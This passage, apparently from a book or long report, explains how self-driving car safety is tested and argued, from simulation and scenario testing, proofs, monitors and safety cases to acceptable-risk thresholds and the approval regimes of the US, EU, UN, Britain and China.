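A simulator contains only what its makers thought to include. Some omissions are deliberate: the Michigan assessment assumed daylight, sunny or cloudy weather, and a 30 mph speed limit. Others are discovered only on the road. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop or test self-driving systems at nine companies in six countries. The interviewees had trouble reproducing shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour, and said simplified scenes may lack objects that turn out to matter. One added that a driving model may behave differently after engineers convert it to run on a vehicle's smaller computer.

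How much this matters depends on what the tester wants to know. The interviewees said a simulator can be good enough for testing steering and planning but unsuitable for testing how well the car detects its surroundings. Even a crude simulator can expose real bugs, but as Dijkstra said of program testing, finding no bugs doesn't show that there are none.

Developers often test chosen situations instead of simulating random traffic. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) distinguishes three levels of detail for describing them. A *functional* scenario is a description in words, such as "a car cuts in". A *logical* scenario gives a range for each quantity, such as the gap and the speed difference. A *concrete* scenario fixes every value, so that a computer can run it. The number of concrete scenarios grows very quickly with the number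 of quantities. If each quantity has ten possible values, five quantities give 100,000 combinations and ten give 10 billion.

ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise even when nothing in the vehicle is broken, classifies scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. Engineers can test known dangers directly, but they have to search for unknown ones, for instance with randomised simulations, and they cannot tell how many remain.

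Hodge and colleagues automate part of this search. One language model writes unusual scenarios, a second criticises them, and a simulator runs the revised versions. They report that this finds more hazards than baseline methods do. But the search starts from a written description of the operating conditions, and they acknowledge that this description may not capture every scenario.

There is no agreed way to measure how much of real traffic a set of scenarios covers. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, summarise a week of discussion among safety specialists from companies, universities and public agencies. The specialists noted that there is no standard set of scenarios, so it is hard to judge whether a developer's set is complete. Testers can count the requirements or lines of code their tests cover,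 but it is unclear how either count relates to real traffic. Song and colleagues' interviewees reported no established method either.

Collecting ever stranger scenarios may also overlook the conditions in which most crashes happen. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of self-driving car crashes involved neither unusual road conditions nor dangerous behaviour beforehand.

### Software designed for testing

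Scenario testing is practical only if a pass in one case is evidence of how the system will perform in others. The Michigan competency test assigns 95% confidence to a pass by assuming that a car which handles one case will very probably handle similar ones. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) checked in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* whether eight open autopilots, including Autoware, are that consistent.

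The researchers checked whether eight autopilots were *rational*, meaning that an autopilot that passes a hard test also passes easier versions, such as ones with more room between the cars. Five were not. In another check, an autopilot called LMDrive merged ahead of an approaching car that was 35 metres from the merge point. When the researchers added a second car behind the first, which should have made no difference, LMDrive waited for both. In earlier work, the same group found autopilots that passed a test and then failed it after the researchers rotated the whole scene on the map.

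An autopilot is *determinate* if, whenever it completes a manoeuvre safely, it would also have been safe starting from any point along the way. None of the eight autopilots was determinate when accelerating, and only one was determinate when braking. In one test, the autopilot of the Carla simulator entered a junction at 5 metres per second, accelerated ahead of an approaching car and stopped safely. The researchers then started it partway through the same manoeuvre, with the same speed and positions as before. This time it accelerated less and was hit.

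The braking results are open to a milder interpretation. Autoware needed 22.1 metres more to stop when the test began at 27.5 metres per second than it needed from that same speed after slowing from 30. A car at 27.5 metres per second covers 22.1 metres in 0.8 seconds, so some of the gap may just be the delay before the brakes take hold. Even so, a tester who had watched Autoware stop from the higher speed would have misjudged the stopping distance from the lower one.

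Li and colleagues conclude that strong safety guarantees are impossible unless developers design autopilots to be rational and determinate. An autopilot could be made determinate by having it repeatedly apply one fixed rule that derives its next state from the current one. Testing a few of the hardest cases would then cover many others. Li and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could guarantee rationality in a system that uses a single neural network to turn camera input into steering, and developers are increasingly building such systems.

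Their tests covered only open autopilots, so commercial ones may be more consistent. The argument also undermines reasoning from a tested scenario to an untested one, but a crash rate estimated from randomly drawn traffic doesn't require the autopilot to be consistent. It depends only on whether the sample represents the road. A developer with an inconsistent autopilot can therefore still estimate its crash rate statistically, but this requires the very long tests that scenario testing was supposed to avoid.

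Li and colleagues also criticise tests that no driver could pass. In one tool's simulations, other vehicles caused 151 of 192 crashes. A tester can't get a meaningful crash rate from such a count without weighting each crash by how often the situation arises on real roads.

### What a proof can establish

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, which is why Dijkstra preferred it to testing. A car that brakes at a constant rate *b* from speed *v* travels *v*<sup>2</sup>/(2*b*) before stopping. An engineer can therefore prove that a car will not hit a stationary obstacle if its program always starts braking at least that far away.

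A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second. On ice, the brakes may slow it by only 2 metres per second every second, and it then needs 100 metres. A proof that the car will stop in time is still valid if it assumes the stronger braking, but the car hits the obstacle because that assumption is false on ice. The same happens if the proof assumes that the camera will detect the obstacle and the camera never does.

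The specialists in Troubitsyna and colleagues' account described formal proof of safety as dependent on context rather than absolute. They knew of successful proofs about software that makes decisions and plans paths, but doubted that anyone could formally model large neural networks. Part of the difficulty is stating what to prove, because the requirement concerns pedestrians, the network receives pixels, and nobody has an exact definition of a pedestrian in pixels.

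Engineers can instead put a simple, verified program around the learned one. This *monitor* checks each proposed action against a rule, such as the braking distance above, and steps in if the action breaks it. Farrell and colleagues report that engineers on the space-debris project mentioned earlier wrote 20 requirements for the robotic arm, and that their monitors could detect faults the engineers introduced on purpose.

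Troubitsyna and colleagues report several doubts about monitors. A strict monitor may stop the machine from doing its job. Designers must also decide whether the monitor or the learned software takes priority when they conflict, and for some learned components there may be no simple rule for a monitor to check.

### Evidence about how engineers built the software

Aviation has long used software whose required failure rates are too low to measure, as Butler and Finelli calculated. Under DO-178C, the industry's guidance for airborne software, developers instead supply evidence about their work. They first classify the software by the worst effect a failure could have, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). The more serious the effect, the more they must document and check, and people who did not write the software must do some of the checks.

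Developers must link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For the rule "brake if there is an obstacle and the car is moving", this takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

Such evidence shows that the engineers worked carefully but does not give a failure rate. The belief that careful work makes failures very rare depends largely on past experience, and Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a short record supports only moderate confidence.

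The method also works poorly for learned software. A neural network's code mostly repeats the same arithmetic on millions of learned numbers, so processing a single image can run nearly all of it. Covering the code therefore tests almost nothing of what the network has learned. According to Troubitsyna and colleagues, engineers still lack a tested theory of what to control during training so that a network behaves correctly. Until engineers have one, the specialists would confine such software to functions where people can accept the consequences of failure, and learn from its use there.

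### How a safety case combines the evidence

To build a safety case, the developer divides the main claim into smaller ones until there is evidence for each. Many developers draw the result as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. Suppose the main claim is that a car will not hit pedestrians at crossings. The developer might argue that the cameras detect the pedestrians, that the software then decides to stop, and that the brakes stop the car in time. Recorded images could support the first claim, simulation the second, and a proof combined with track tests the third.

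A reader who is 95% sure of each of the three claims, and whose doubts about them are independent, can be only 86% sure that all three are true. With ten such claims, the figure falls to 60%. Doubts in a real safety case are seldom independent, because several claims may rely on the same poor simulator. The specialists at the seminar regarded combining confidence across a whole case as an unsolved problem.

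UL 4600 is a standard for assessing the safety cases of autonomous products, covering hardware and software. It specifies what a developer's safety case must address but sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no fixed list of tests. A developer could therefore submit a crash estimate like Michigan's, a proof about braking and records of careful development, and explain what each contributes. Liu and colleagues object that UL 4600, like older standards, concentrates on the vehicle's own systems and does not adequately evaluate how the vehicle behaves among other drivers. Safety cases are also hard to compare because their structure varies by industry and purpose.

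A deeper objection is that safety cases invite *confirmation bias*, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already believes. The developer starts from the conclusion that the system is safe, looks for support, and usually wants to release the product. The Michigan simulator's 2.93 crashes against the real 3.00 would seem to be excellent evidence for the claim "our simulation is realistic". A reader who hoped to confirm that claim might stop there, without asking whether anyone had adjusted the simulator to match the real figure.

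Troubitsyna and colleagues note that a manufacturer may also argue that a crash doesn't count because it was a freak event, someone else was at fault, or the next software version fixes the problem. Any of these arguments may be correct, but a manufacturer that always accepts them will never find the car unsafe.

One remedy is for developers to state beforehand what would show each claim to be false, and then watch for it. The specialists proposed attaching measurable indicators to individual claims, such as how often a component fails, so that a bad trend counts against the claim even without a crash. This doesn't help with dangers that no claim covers, though an outside reviewer may spot some of them.

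### When testers decide to stop

None of the nine people Song and colleagues interviewed described a universal rule for when companies should stop testing. One judged results against requirements fixed before testing began. Two used measures of performance and coverage to decide whether more tests were needed. One company released its system in phases, with a mileage target for each. Another interviewee found it difficult to say how many miles would show that a system was mature. Two relied partly on experience when the numbers were inconclusive.

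Two interviewees also said that limited time and equipment can reduce coverage or force a team to accept known limitations. A team that stops testing when time runs out has no acceptance criterion in the sense used here, because it did not choose when to stop based on what the results would show. Some serious failures appeared only occasionally, and testers could not reproduce them under the same conditions. The interviewees had no general solution for such failures.

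Nine interviews cannot show how common any of these practices is. The researchers recruited seven of the nine interviewees through personal or professional contacts, and relied on the interviewees' accounts without inspecting the companies' tests. Still, the interviewees worked at different companies, and none had a generally effective way to set the final acceptance criterion. One, a system analyst with nine years in the field, structures the evidence as a formal safety argument but still found it difficult to settle the top claim, that the car is safe enough. Settling that claim may require ethical, legal and organisational judgement.

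## How safe is safe enough, and who sets the level?

Two officials could agree that a self-driving car will cause 0.87 deaths per 100 million miles, 20% below the American rate of 1.09 in 2013, and still disagree about whether to approve it. One might approve it because it would save lives, while the other might refuse because sober drivers do better or because too many of the dead would be pedestrians. More testing would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree on how safe the car is.

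### Rules for setting the level

An absolute limit, such as aviation's one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, gives makers a target before they start designing and stays the same whatever the machine replaces. *Derivation of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving cars using railway experience* proposes a similar approach for cars, based on European railways' harmonised risk criteria.

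The aviation figure would be extremely strict on the road. If each death counts as a catastrophic failure, a fleet averaging 25 miles per hour could cause at most one death every 25 billion miles, which would make it about 270 times safer than American drivers were in 2013. No road test could show that before release, and a regulator who required it would keep out cars that were ten times safer than those drivers.

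Under the British rule that risk must be *as low as reasonably practicable*, a maker has to keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth, so the maker needs to know where the risk comes from. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) gives the example of a system that fails if component C fails, or if some software and its mechanical back-up fail together. The back-up fails once in 100 times and C once in 100,000. Engineers who assume that the software practically never fails will spend their money on C. But if the software also fails once in 100 times, independently of the back-up, the two fail together once in 10,000 times, which is ten times as often as C. In that case, the engineers should have spent the money on the software and its back-up.

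How much testing is practicable depends on its cost. Ashmore, who works at the British government's defence laboratory, estimates that a 32-core computer could try every possible input to a small control program, about 134 million of them, within a day. A developer could hardly call that too expensive, even if no standard requires it. But the rule alone sets no upper limit on risk. If every improvement is expensive, a system can satisfy the rule and still pose a large risk, and the developer usually estimates the costs.

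A regulator can instead require that the machine do no worse than whatever it replaces. Amsterdam could have applied this rule by comparing Smart Check with its caseworkers. But the caseworkers were biased too, and a program with the same bias would have passed.

Another rule is that people and machines together must cause less total harm than people would alone. In 2017 a German ethics commission held that licensing automated driving is justifiable only if it promises less harm than human driving. Engineers call this *positive risk balance* (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*). Engineers usually calculate it per mile, which can mislead. If self-driving cars cause 20% fewer deaths per mile but cheap rides lead people to travel 30% farther, total deaths rise by 4%.

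Britain has chosen a standard of conduct. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, self-driving vehicles must make the roads safer overall and be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, which the Department for Transport describes as the legal benchmark for judging human driving. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on ten draft safety principles, proposes to judge vehicles by their behaviour, such as whether they anticipate hazards and adapt to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more exact standard, a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

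The British government decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials will be too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, and crash totals will come too late to inform the approval decision. The government expects that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will together be as safe as careful drivers. This is the rule's weak point, because a vehicle could behave well in every test and still have a rare fault that no careful driver has.

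### Which human drivers?

A comparison with human drivers depends on which drivers the regulator chooses. The table compares the car that has 0.87 deaths per 100 million miles with three benchmarks. The second row removes the 29% of deaths that Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what's safe enough?* attributes to alcohol, but does not adjust for the miles that drunk drivers cover. The third row also removes a fifth of the remaining deaths, a round number chosen to illustrate the effect of automatic emergency braking.

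| Human benchmark | Deaths per 100 million miles | The car's death rate, by comparison | Miles without a death to show a machine is no worse (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 1.09 | 20% lower | 275 million |
| Sober drivers | 0.77 | 13% higher | 387 million |
| Sober drivers of cars with automatic braking | 0.62 | 41% higher | 484 million |

Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, warn of what they call a *risk subsidy*. A maker adds automatic braking, which saves lives, along with self-driving software that causes some deaths, though fewer than the braking prevents. The car is still safer than the average vehicle on the road, which is older and often lacks automatic braking, so the maker can advertise the software as a safety improvement. They cite an analysis in which early users of one driver-assistance feature crashed an estimated 11% more often with the feature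 on than with it off, although the cars still seemed much safer than the national fleet.

Location can matter more than the driver. Koopman and Widen report that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. They also give more recent national rates of one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom. A car twice as safe as the average American driver would therefore still kill about 30% more people per mile than the average British driver. The British draft requires comparisons with sober, attentive and law-abiding drivers in similar places.

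The choice of benchmark should depend on what people would do without the machine. If a robotaxi takes home people who would otherwise have driven drunk, the benchmark should include the crashes they would have caused. Someone choosing between two new cars with automatic braking, only one of which has self-driving software, needs to know how much safety the software adds.

### What an average can hide

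In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines robotaxis whose passengers never die but which triple the risk to pedestrians. If 7,000 of 40,000 road deaths had been pedestrians, pedestrian deaths would rise to 21,000. If no one else died, total deaths would still fall by almost half.

The same thing happened in HMRC's Child Benefit checks. About 90% of the Northern Irish claimants HMRC investigated were eligible, compared with about 61% overall. But there were so few of them that leaving them out would lower the overall figure by only about one percentage point, so a manager watching the average would hardly have noticed them.

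A 2020 European Commission ethics report, cited by Koopman and Widen, recommends that no category of road user face more risk than before, even if total harm falls. The British draft is weaker because it asks only that vehicles avoid a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group, which seems to permit some increase. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, had warned the government that aggregate comparisons with human drivers could hide important differences.

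Protecting every group is hard because a tester can divide people in endless ways. If a machine treats 20 groups no worse than before, and each separate test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one group will appear worse off is 64%. Small groups also produce few failures to count. Officials therefore have to name the groups before the test and accept that some results will be uncertain.

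Koopman would set several thresholds and require a machine to meet all of them. It should do no worse than people on average, impose no substantial extra risk on any group, break traffic rules only with good reason, and have no known defect of the kind that leads to a recall. A single weighted score would allow large gains for passengers to offset losses for pedestrians. The absence of known defects isn't enough on its own. If every car in a city drove like an average 18-year-old, engineers might find nothing specific to fix, but the roads could be more dangerous than they are now.

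### The case for releasing early

Each extra threshold takes time to meet, and people go on dying in crashes while they wait. Nidhi Kalra, co-author of *Driving to Safety*, and David Groves estimated the cost of that delay in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their 500 scenarios for the United States:

| | Early release | Late release |
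|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with the average driver | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they cover 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-release scenario, the cars are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, five years before cars go on sale in the late-release scenario. Early release saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios, and in most of them it also saved more in the near term.

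The number of lives self-driving cars would save depends heavily on how much they improve after release. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If self-driving cars covered 80% of the miles driven and stayed 10% safer than people, they would prevent about 3,000 deaths a year. If they became 90% safer, they would prevent about 27,000. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, also allow for other influences, including changes in how much people travel and whether cars already sold can be upgraded.

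RAND expects early release to speed up improvement because the software learns from varied driving and small test fleets accumulate miles slowly. But developers can also learn from simulation and supervised driving, and the more they learn that way, the less a delay slows improvement. Waymo built its record with cars it operates itself in selected cities, which is neither a small test fleet nor mass sales, so the record doesn't show how much faster the software would have improved with mass sales. More experience also doesn't guarantee improvement, since one bad update can make a whole fleet worse.

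A regulator would also struggle to apply a 10% threshold, because it takes billions of miles of driving to demonstrate so small an improvement in the death rate. Kalra acknowledges that there is no accepted way to tell whether a car is safer than a human driver. Some cars released as 10% safer would therefore turn out to be less safe than human drivers, and the scenario above does not account for them.

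Koopman and Widen object that early release can expose today's road users to extra risk for the benefit of later ones. They think future benefits should count for less because those benefits may never arrive. They point out that a self-driving car killed someone during testing in 2018, after far fewer miles than human drivers average per death. The victims of such crashes may never have agreed to take part in the testing. A defender of early release can answer that nobody consents to sharing the road with drunk drivers either, and that a safer car lowers the risk for most people immediately. That is a good answer if someone has shown that the car is safer for pedestrians too.

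Early deaths could also destroy public trust. Kalra herself warns that a backlash against even a fairly safe car could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all. She thinks the right threshold probably lies between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. When the study came out, her husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company he had co-founded. RAND disclosed this and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

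### How much safer the public wants machines to be

Research on acceptable risk goes back to 1969, when the engineer Chauncey Starr inferred from accident statistics and economic data that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from ones imposed on them. In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues asked people directly how much risk they would accept.

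Researchers at Tianjin University in China later used the direct method for self-driving cars, and their respondents wanted the cars to be four to five times as safe as ordinary ones. ASIS, an association of security professionals, equates this to about three to five deaths per 100,000, compared with a global rate of 17.4. The lead researcher was surprised because some regulators had suggested that twice as safe might be enough. Koopman and Widen read the same study as showing that people would only tolerate cars four to five times as safe, and that broad acceptance would require a hundredfold improvement.

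In December 2024 the British consultancy DG Cities asked a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK whether they would use a self-driving vehicle at various levels of safety. Suraci, in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, reports the answers:

| Compared with a careful and competent driver, the vehicle is | Willing to use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
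| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

In a second survey in February 2025, support for widespread introduction almost doubled if the vehicles would reduce deaths and serious injuries by 10% rather than leave them unchanged. People gave these answers knowing little about the current level of harm. In the first survey, 92% underestimated how many people had been killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023. The average guess was 11,402, and the official figure was 29,711. Being willing to ride in such vehicles is also different from being willing to walk past them every day.

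*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) summarises research on why people demand more of machines than of other people. They tend to distrust algorithms, feel more outrage when a machine causes harm, and prefer a person to be in control even when the outcome is the same. One study found that pedestrians and cyclists favoured self-driving vehicles more than regular drivers did, perhaps because human drivers endanger them most.

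DG Cities also helped to run six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk for the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). The participants were not a representative sample. Most found the average driver too low a benchmark, and they accepted "careful and competent" only once it was clear that this meant a higher standard. The researchers recommended defining it as the standard of the very best drivers. The government's draft sets a lower standard, because many sober, attentive, law-abiding drivers are not among the very best. Support for "careful and competent" in the workshops may therefore overstate support for the draft.

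### Who chooses

Legislators have the best claim to decide how much risk everyone must bear, because voters can remove them. But few legislators can judge a crash model, and a vague law lets them avoid blame for a particular number. The Law Commissions, Britain's official law-reform bodies, consulted on three levels of safety: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. Respondents agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but agreed on little else. The Commissions recommended leaving the choice to the transport minister. Parliament set a minimum in the Act and left the minister to work out the details.

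Ministers and regulators can employ specialists and see evidence from every applicant, but their incentives conflict. The public will blame them for a death in a vehicle they approved, but hardly anyone will blame them for deaths that an earlier approval might have prevented. They may also want the investment that a new industry brings. The Act allows the British government to set a standard above careful and competent, and several respondents asked for one. Industry respondents replied that a higher standard would be unrealistic, impossible to measure and out of line with emerging international rules. Partly for these reasons, the government proposed the minimum. The reasons may be good, but the companies that know most about what can be measured also benefit from a lower standard.

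Standards committees have detailed engineering knowledge, and many of their members work for companies that must later meet the standard. The safety specialists in Troubitsyna and colleagues' account, who included Koopman and Widen, reported conflicts on these committees between engineers and corporate interests, and judged some of the resulting standards poor. They also complained that people had used SAE J3016, which only defines levels of driving automation, to persuade policymakers that risk rises steadily with each level. They believed risk was highest at the middle levels.

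Developers know the most about their machines, including the near misses that outsiders never hear about. They also have the most to gain from a low safety threshold, although a serious crash could ruin them. Participants in the British workshops wanted the government to set the level and an independent body to check it, and they distrusted information directly from manufacturers.

Courts set a level of safety after harm has occurred, by deciding whether someone was negligent, meaning less careful than an ordinarily prudent person. A judge has no product to sell and can examine a single crash closely. But the court hears from the injured person without hearing from the people the machine saved. A court may also consider a narrower question than a safety engineer would. If another driver runs a red light and hits a self-driving car, the court may blame that driver even though, as Koopman points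 out, the car may have had time to stop.

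## Who approves self-driving cars and aircraft software?

Courts judge a machine after it has hurt someone. Most governments also want someone to judge cars and aircraft beforehand, but they differ on who should do it. In every system below, the maker produces nearly all the evidence, but the systems differ in who reviews it, what the reviewer can refuse, and who is responsible for a failure.

| What needs approval | Who reads the evidence before use | What the reader can refuse | Who answers for a failure |
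|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, US federal rules | Nobody, unless the car needs an exemption | The exemption | The maker, through recalls and lawsuits |
| Cars in California | Two state agencies | Permits to test, deploy or carry paying passengers | The permit holder |
| Cars in the EU | A national approval authority | Type approval | The maker |
| Cars in Britain (full system due in late 2027) | The transport minister's officials | Authorisation | The company that the authorisation names |
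| Cars in China | The industry ministry and local authorities | Product approval and road permits | The operator and the maker |
| American airliners | The federal regulator, partly through the maker's own staff | The type certificate | The maker |

### American cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal safety standards for vehicles but does not approve cars before they are sold. The maker certifies that its car complies, and NHTSA may test the car later and order a recall. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), no federal regulation covers automated driving yet. A company that installs self-driving software in an ordinary car, with a steering wheel and pedals, therefore does not have to certify how the software drives.

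US carmakers don't need federal permission for new driving software, but they do need it for a car without manual controls, because some safety standards assume a human driver. The maker must persuade the regulator, NHTSA, that the car would be as safe as one that complies, and an exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Nuro received the first exemption for a self-driving vehicle in 2020, for a delivery robot without side mirrors or a normal windscreen.

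NHTSA has proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. Its head said the agency would "absolutely" consider doing the same for steering wheels, as Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026) reports. The government is also working on requirements for how the cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA is updating its guidance as well. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving System Guidance* (2026) lists safety cases among the possible chapters, but the guidance is voluntary and the comment period runs until July 2027.

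States decide who may drive on their roads, and some use that power to vet the software. In California, a company needs separate permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test with a safety driver, to test without one, and to deploy. It needs another from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. Cities can't veto these permits, and in August 2023 the commission voted 3–1 to let Waymo and Cruise run paid services in San Francisco at all hours, over the objections of city officials.

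Two bills in Congress would introduce safety cases. One, the SELF DRIVE Act, would make manufacturers certify their own systems against a safety-case standard and would raise the 2,500 limit to 90,000. It passed a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, but by May the full committee had not scheduled a vote, according to Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026). Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* reports that the standards would be due by September 2027.

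The other bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard for self-driving trucks. Makers would then have to certify, through a safety case, that their trucks are at least as safe as human-driven ones. The maker would take on the driver's duties, but FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* stresses that the bill leaves liability for crashes to the courts.

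A self-certified safety case is a weaker safeguard than its name suggests, because the maker both writes the argument and decides that it succeeds. Such arguments are known to be prone to confirmation bias. The SELF DRIVE Act would also bar states from prohibiting automated driving systems "in whole or in part" and from demanding crash data that companies already send to a federal database, according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026). If courts read the limit on state prohibitions broadly, California could lose its power to refuse a permit without any federal official gaining that power.

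A rival Senate bill, the Stay in Your Lane Act, would require manufacturers to define the conditions in which their self-driving cars can operate, and would ban the cars from driving themselves outside those conditions. Reason, a libertarian magazine, sees commercial interests behind both bills and criticizes both sides for not addressing the crash data.

### Type approval in Europe

In the EU, a national authority must approve the driving system before the vehicle goes on sale, under rules set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The maker submits a description of the system, its own acceptance criteria, its test results and a declaration that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The authority, or a technical service acting for it, assesses the safety argument and audits how the maker manages safety. It also spot-checks whether the maker follows the processes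 it describes, and tests the vehicle in the most relevant traffic situations.

Some of these tests have exact pass marks. A car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who is in plain view and walks into its path at no more than 5 km/h. If the pedestrian was hidden, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before any impact.

When another vehicle cuts in, the pass mark depends on how much time the car has. Suppose the car is closing on the other vehicle at *v* metres per second. The regulation assumes that it needs 0.1 seconds to start braking and 0.3 seconds more to reach full braking, which slows it by 6 metres per second every second. The figures in the regulation follow from

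*t* = *v* / (2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.3/2

where *t* is the time to collision, in seconds, at the moment of the cut-in. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, *t* is 1.64 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of about 27 metres. The car must avoid the crash if it has at least that long and could see the other vehicle for 0.72 seconds beforehand. With less time, a collision is not automatically a failure. The formula thus deals with Li and colleagues' complaint about tests that no driver could pass.

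There is no set pass mark for overall risk. The maker chooses its own criterion, though a footnote suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation. At RAND's average of 25 miles per hour, that is one death per 250 million miles, or about 2.7 times as many miles per death as American drivers had in 2013. Showing by driving alone that a system meets the suggested rate would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for RAND's fleet of 100 cars. An authority therefore has to rely on the maker's argument about overall risk, the measure that matters most.

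Approval means the authority accepts the risk that remains when the vehicle enters service. The maker is still responsible for the system's safety over its lifetime.

The scheme also covers only automated parking and vehicles that drive in a predefined area or on a fixed route. Makers have had to use a small-series procedure limited to 1,500 registrations of each type a year, according to Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU law. In March 2026, an amendment lifted this limit for automated valet parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). Member states can still regulate where approved vehicles drive.

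### The UN rules

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulation voted for two identical sets of rules on automated driving, one under a 1958 treaty and one under a 1998 treaty. The 62 parties to the 1958 treaty recognise each other's approvals, so a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the United States, China and Canada voted for the rules under the 1998 treaty, which has no mutual recognition. Each of these countries decides what to put in its own law, and the law firm Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text.

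The version for the 1958 treaty is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties on 30 July that they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the version will then count as adopted and take effect at once. Blocking it would take objections from 13 of the 62 parties by the end of January 2027. An official of the forum expects the rules to take effect that month.

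The draft UNECE rules require an automated driving system to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Makers must submit a safety case, undergo audits of their safety management, record driving data and report serious events after release. They must use track tests, road tests and simulation, and show that the simulation is credible. The authority can ask for demonstrations or further tests. Sidley notes that the draft has general requirements, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but no numerical ones. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*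 (2026).

That flexibility is sensible, since no fixed set of tests could cover all of traffic, but it makes the process depend heavily on how hard the authority questions the maker. This matters even more under mutual recognition, where countries accept each other's approvals. At a meeting in January, Switzerland's representative asked whether authorities in countries that receive an approved vehicle would also have the powers in one paragraph of the rules. Britain's representative replied that only the authority that grants the approval would have them. If makers can choose where to apply, approval from one lenient authority could give them access to dozens of markets.

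### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds an authorisation step, in which the transport minister decides whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. Officials will use a set of safety principles, now in draft, to make this decision. The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The full system should be ready by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026). A 2018 law let the minister list vehicles as automated, but no vehicle was on the list by June 2026, according to Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026), lawyers at DAC Beachcroft.

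The UK government planned pilots of self-driving taxis and buses from spring 2026, before the full system takes effect. Under the 2024 Act these services need a permit, and a taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority. British councils can therefore refuse a taxi-like service, which San Francisco had no power to do.

Under the Act, each authorised vehicle has a named company that is responsible for how it drives, and the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drove itself. It is a crime to withhold safety information from the regulator or to give it false information, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies as a result.

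China also requires permission in advance. Under a scheme that four ministries announced in November 2023, a maker and an operator apply together, and the vehicle needs approval both as a product and for particular roads. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved the first two models under the scheme. The Changan model could drive itself in traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h, and the Arcfox model could do so on certain expressways in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. Both still needed a driver ready to take over. Robotaxi companies get their permits from cities, which set the districts and conditions for operating. China's representative told the UN working group in January 2026 that the country's national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions.

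### Aircraft makers as their own inspectors

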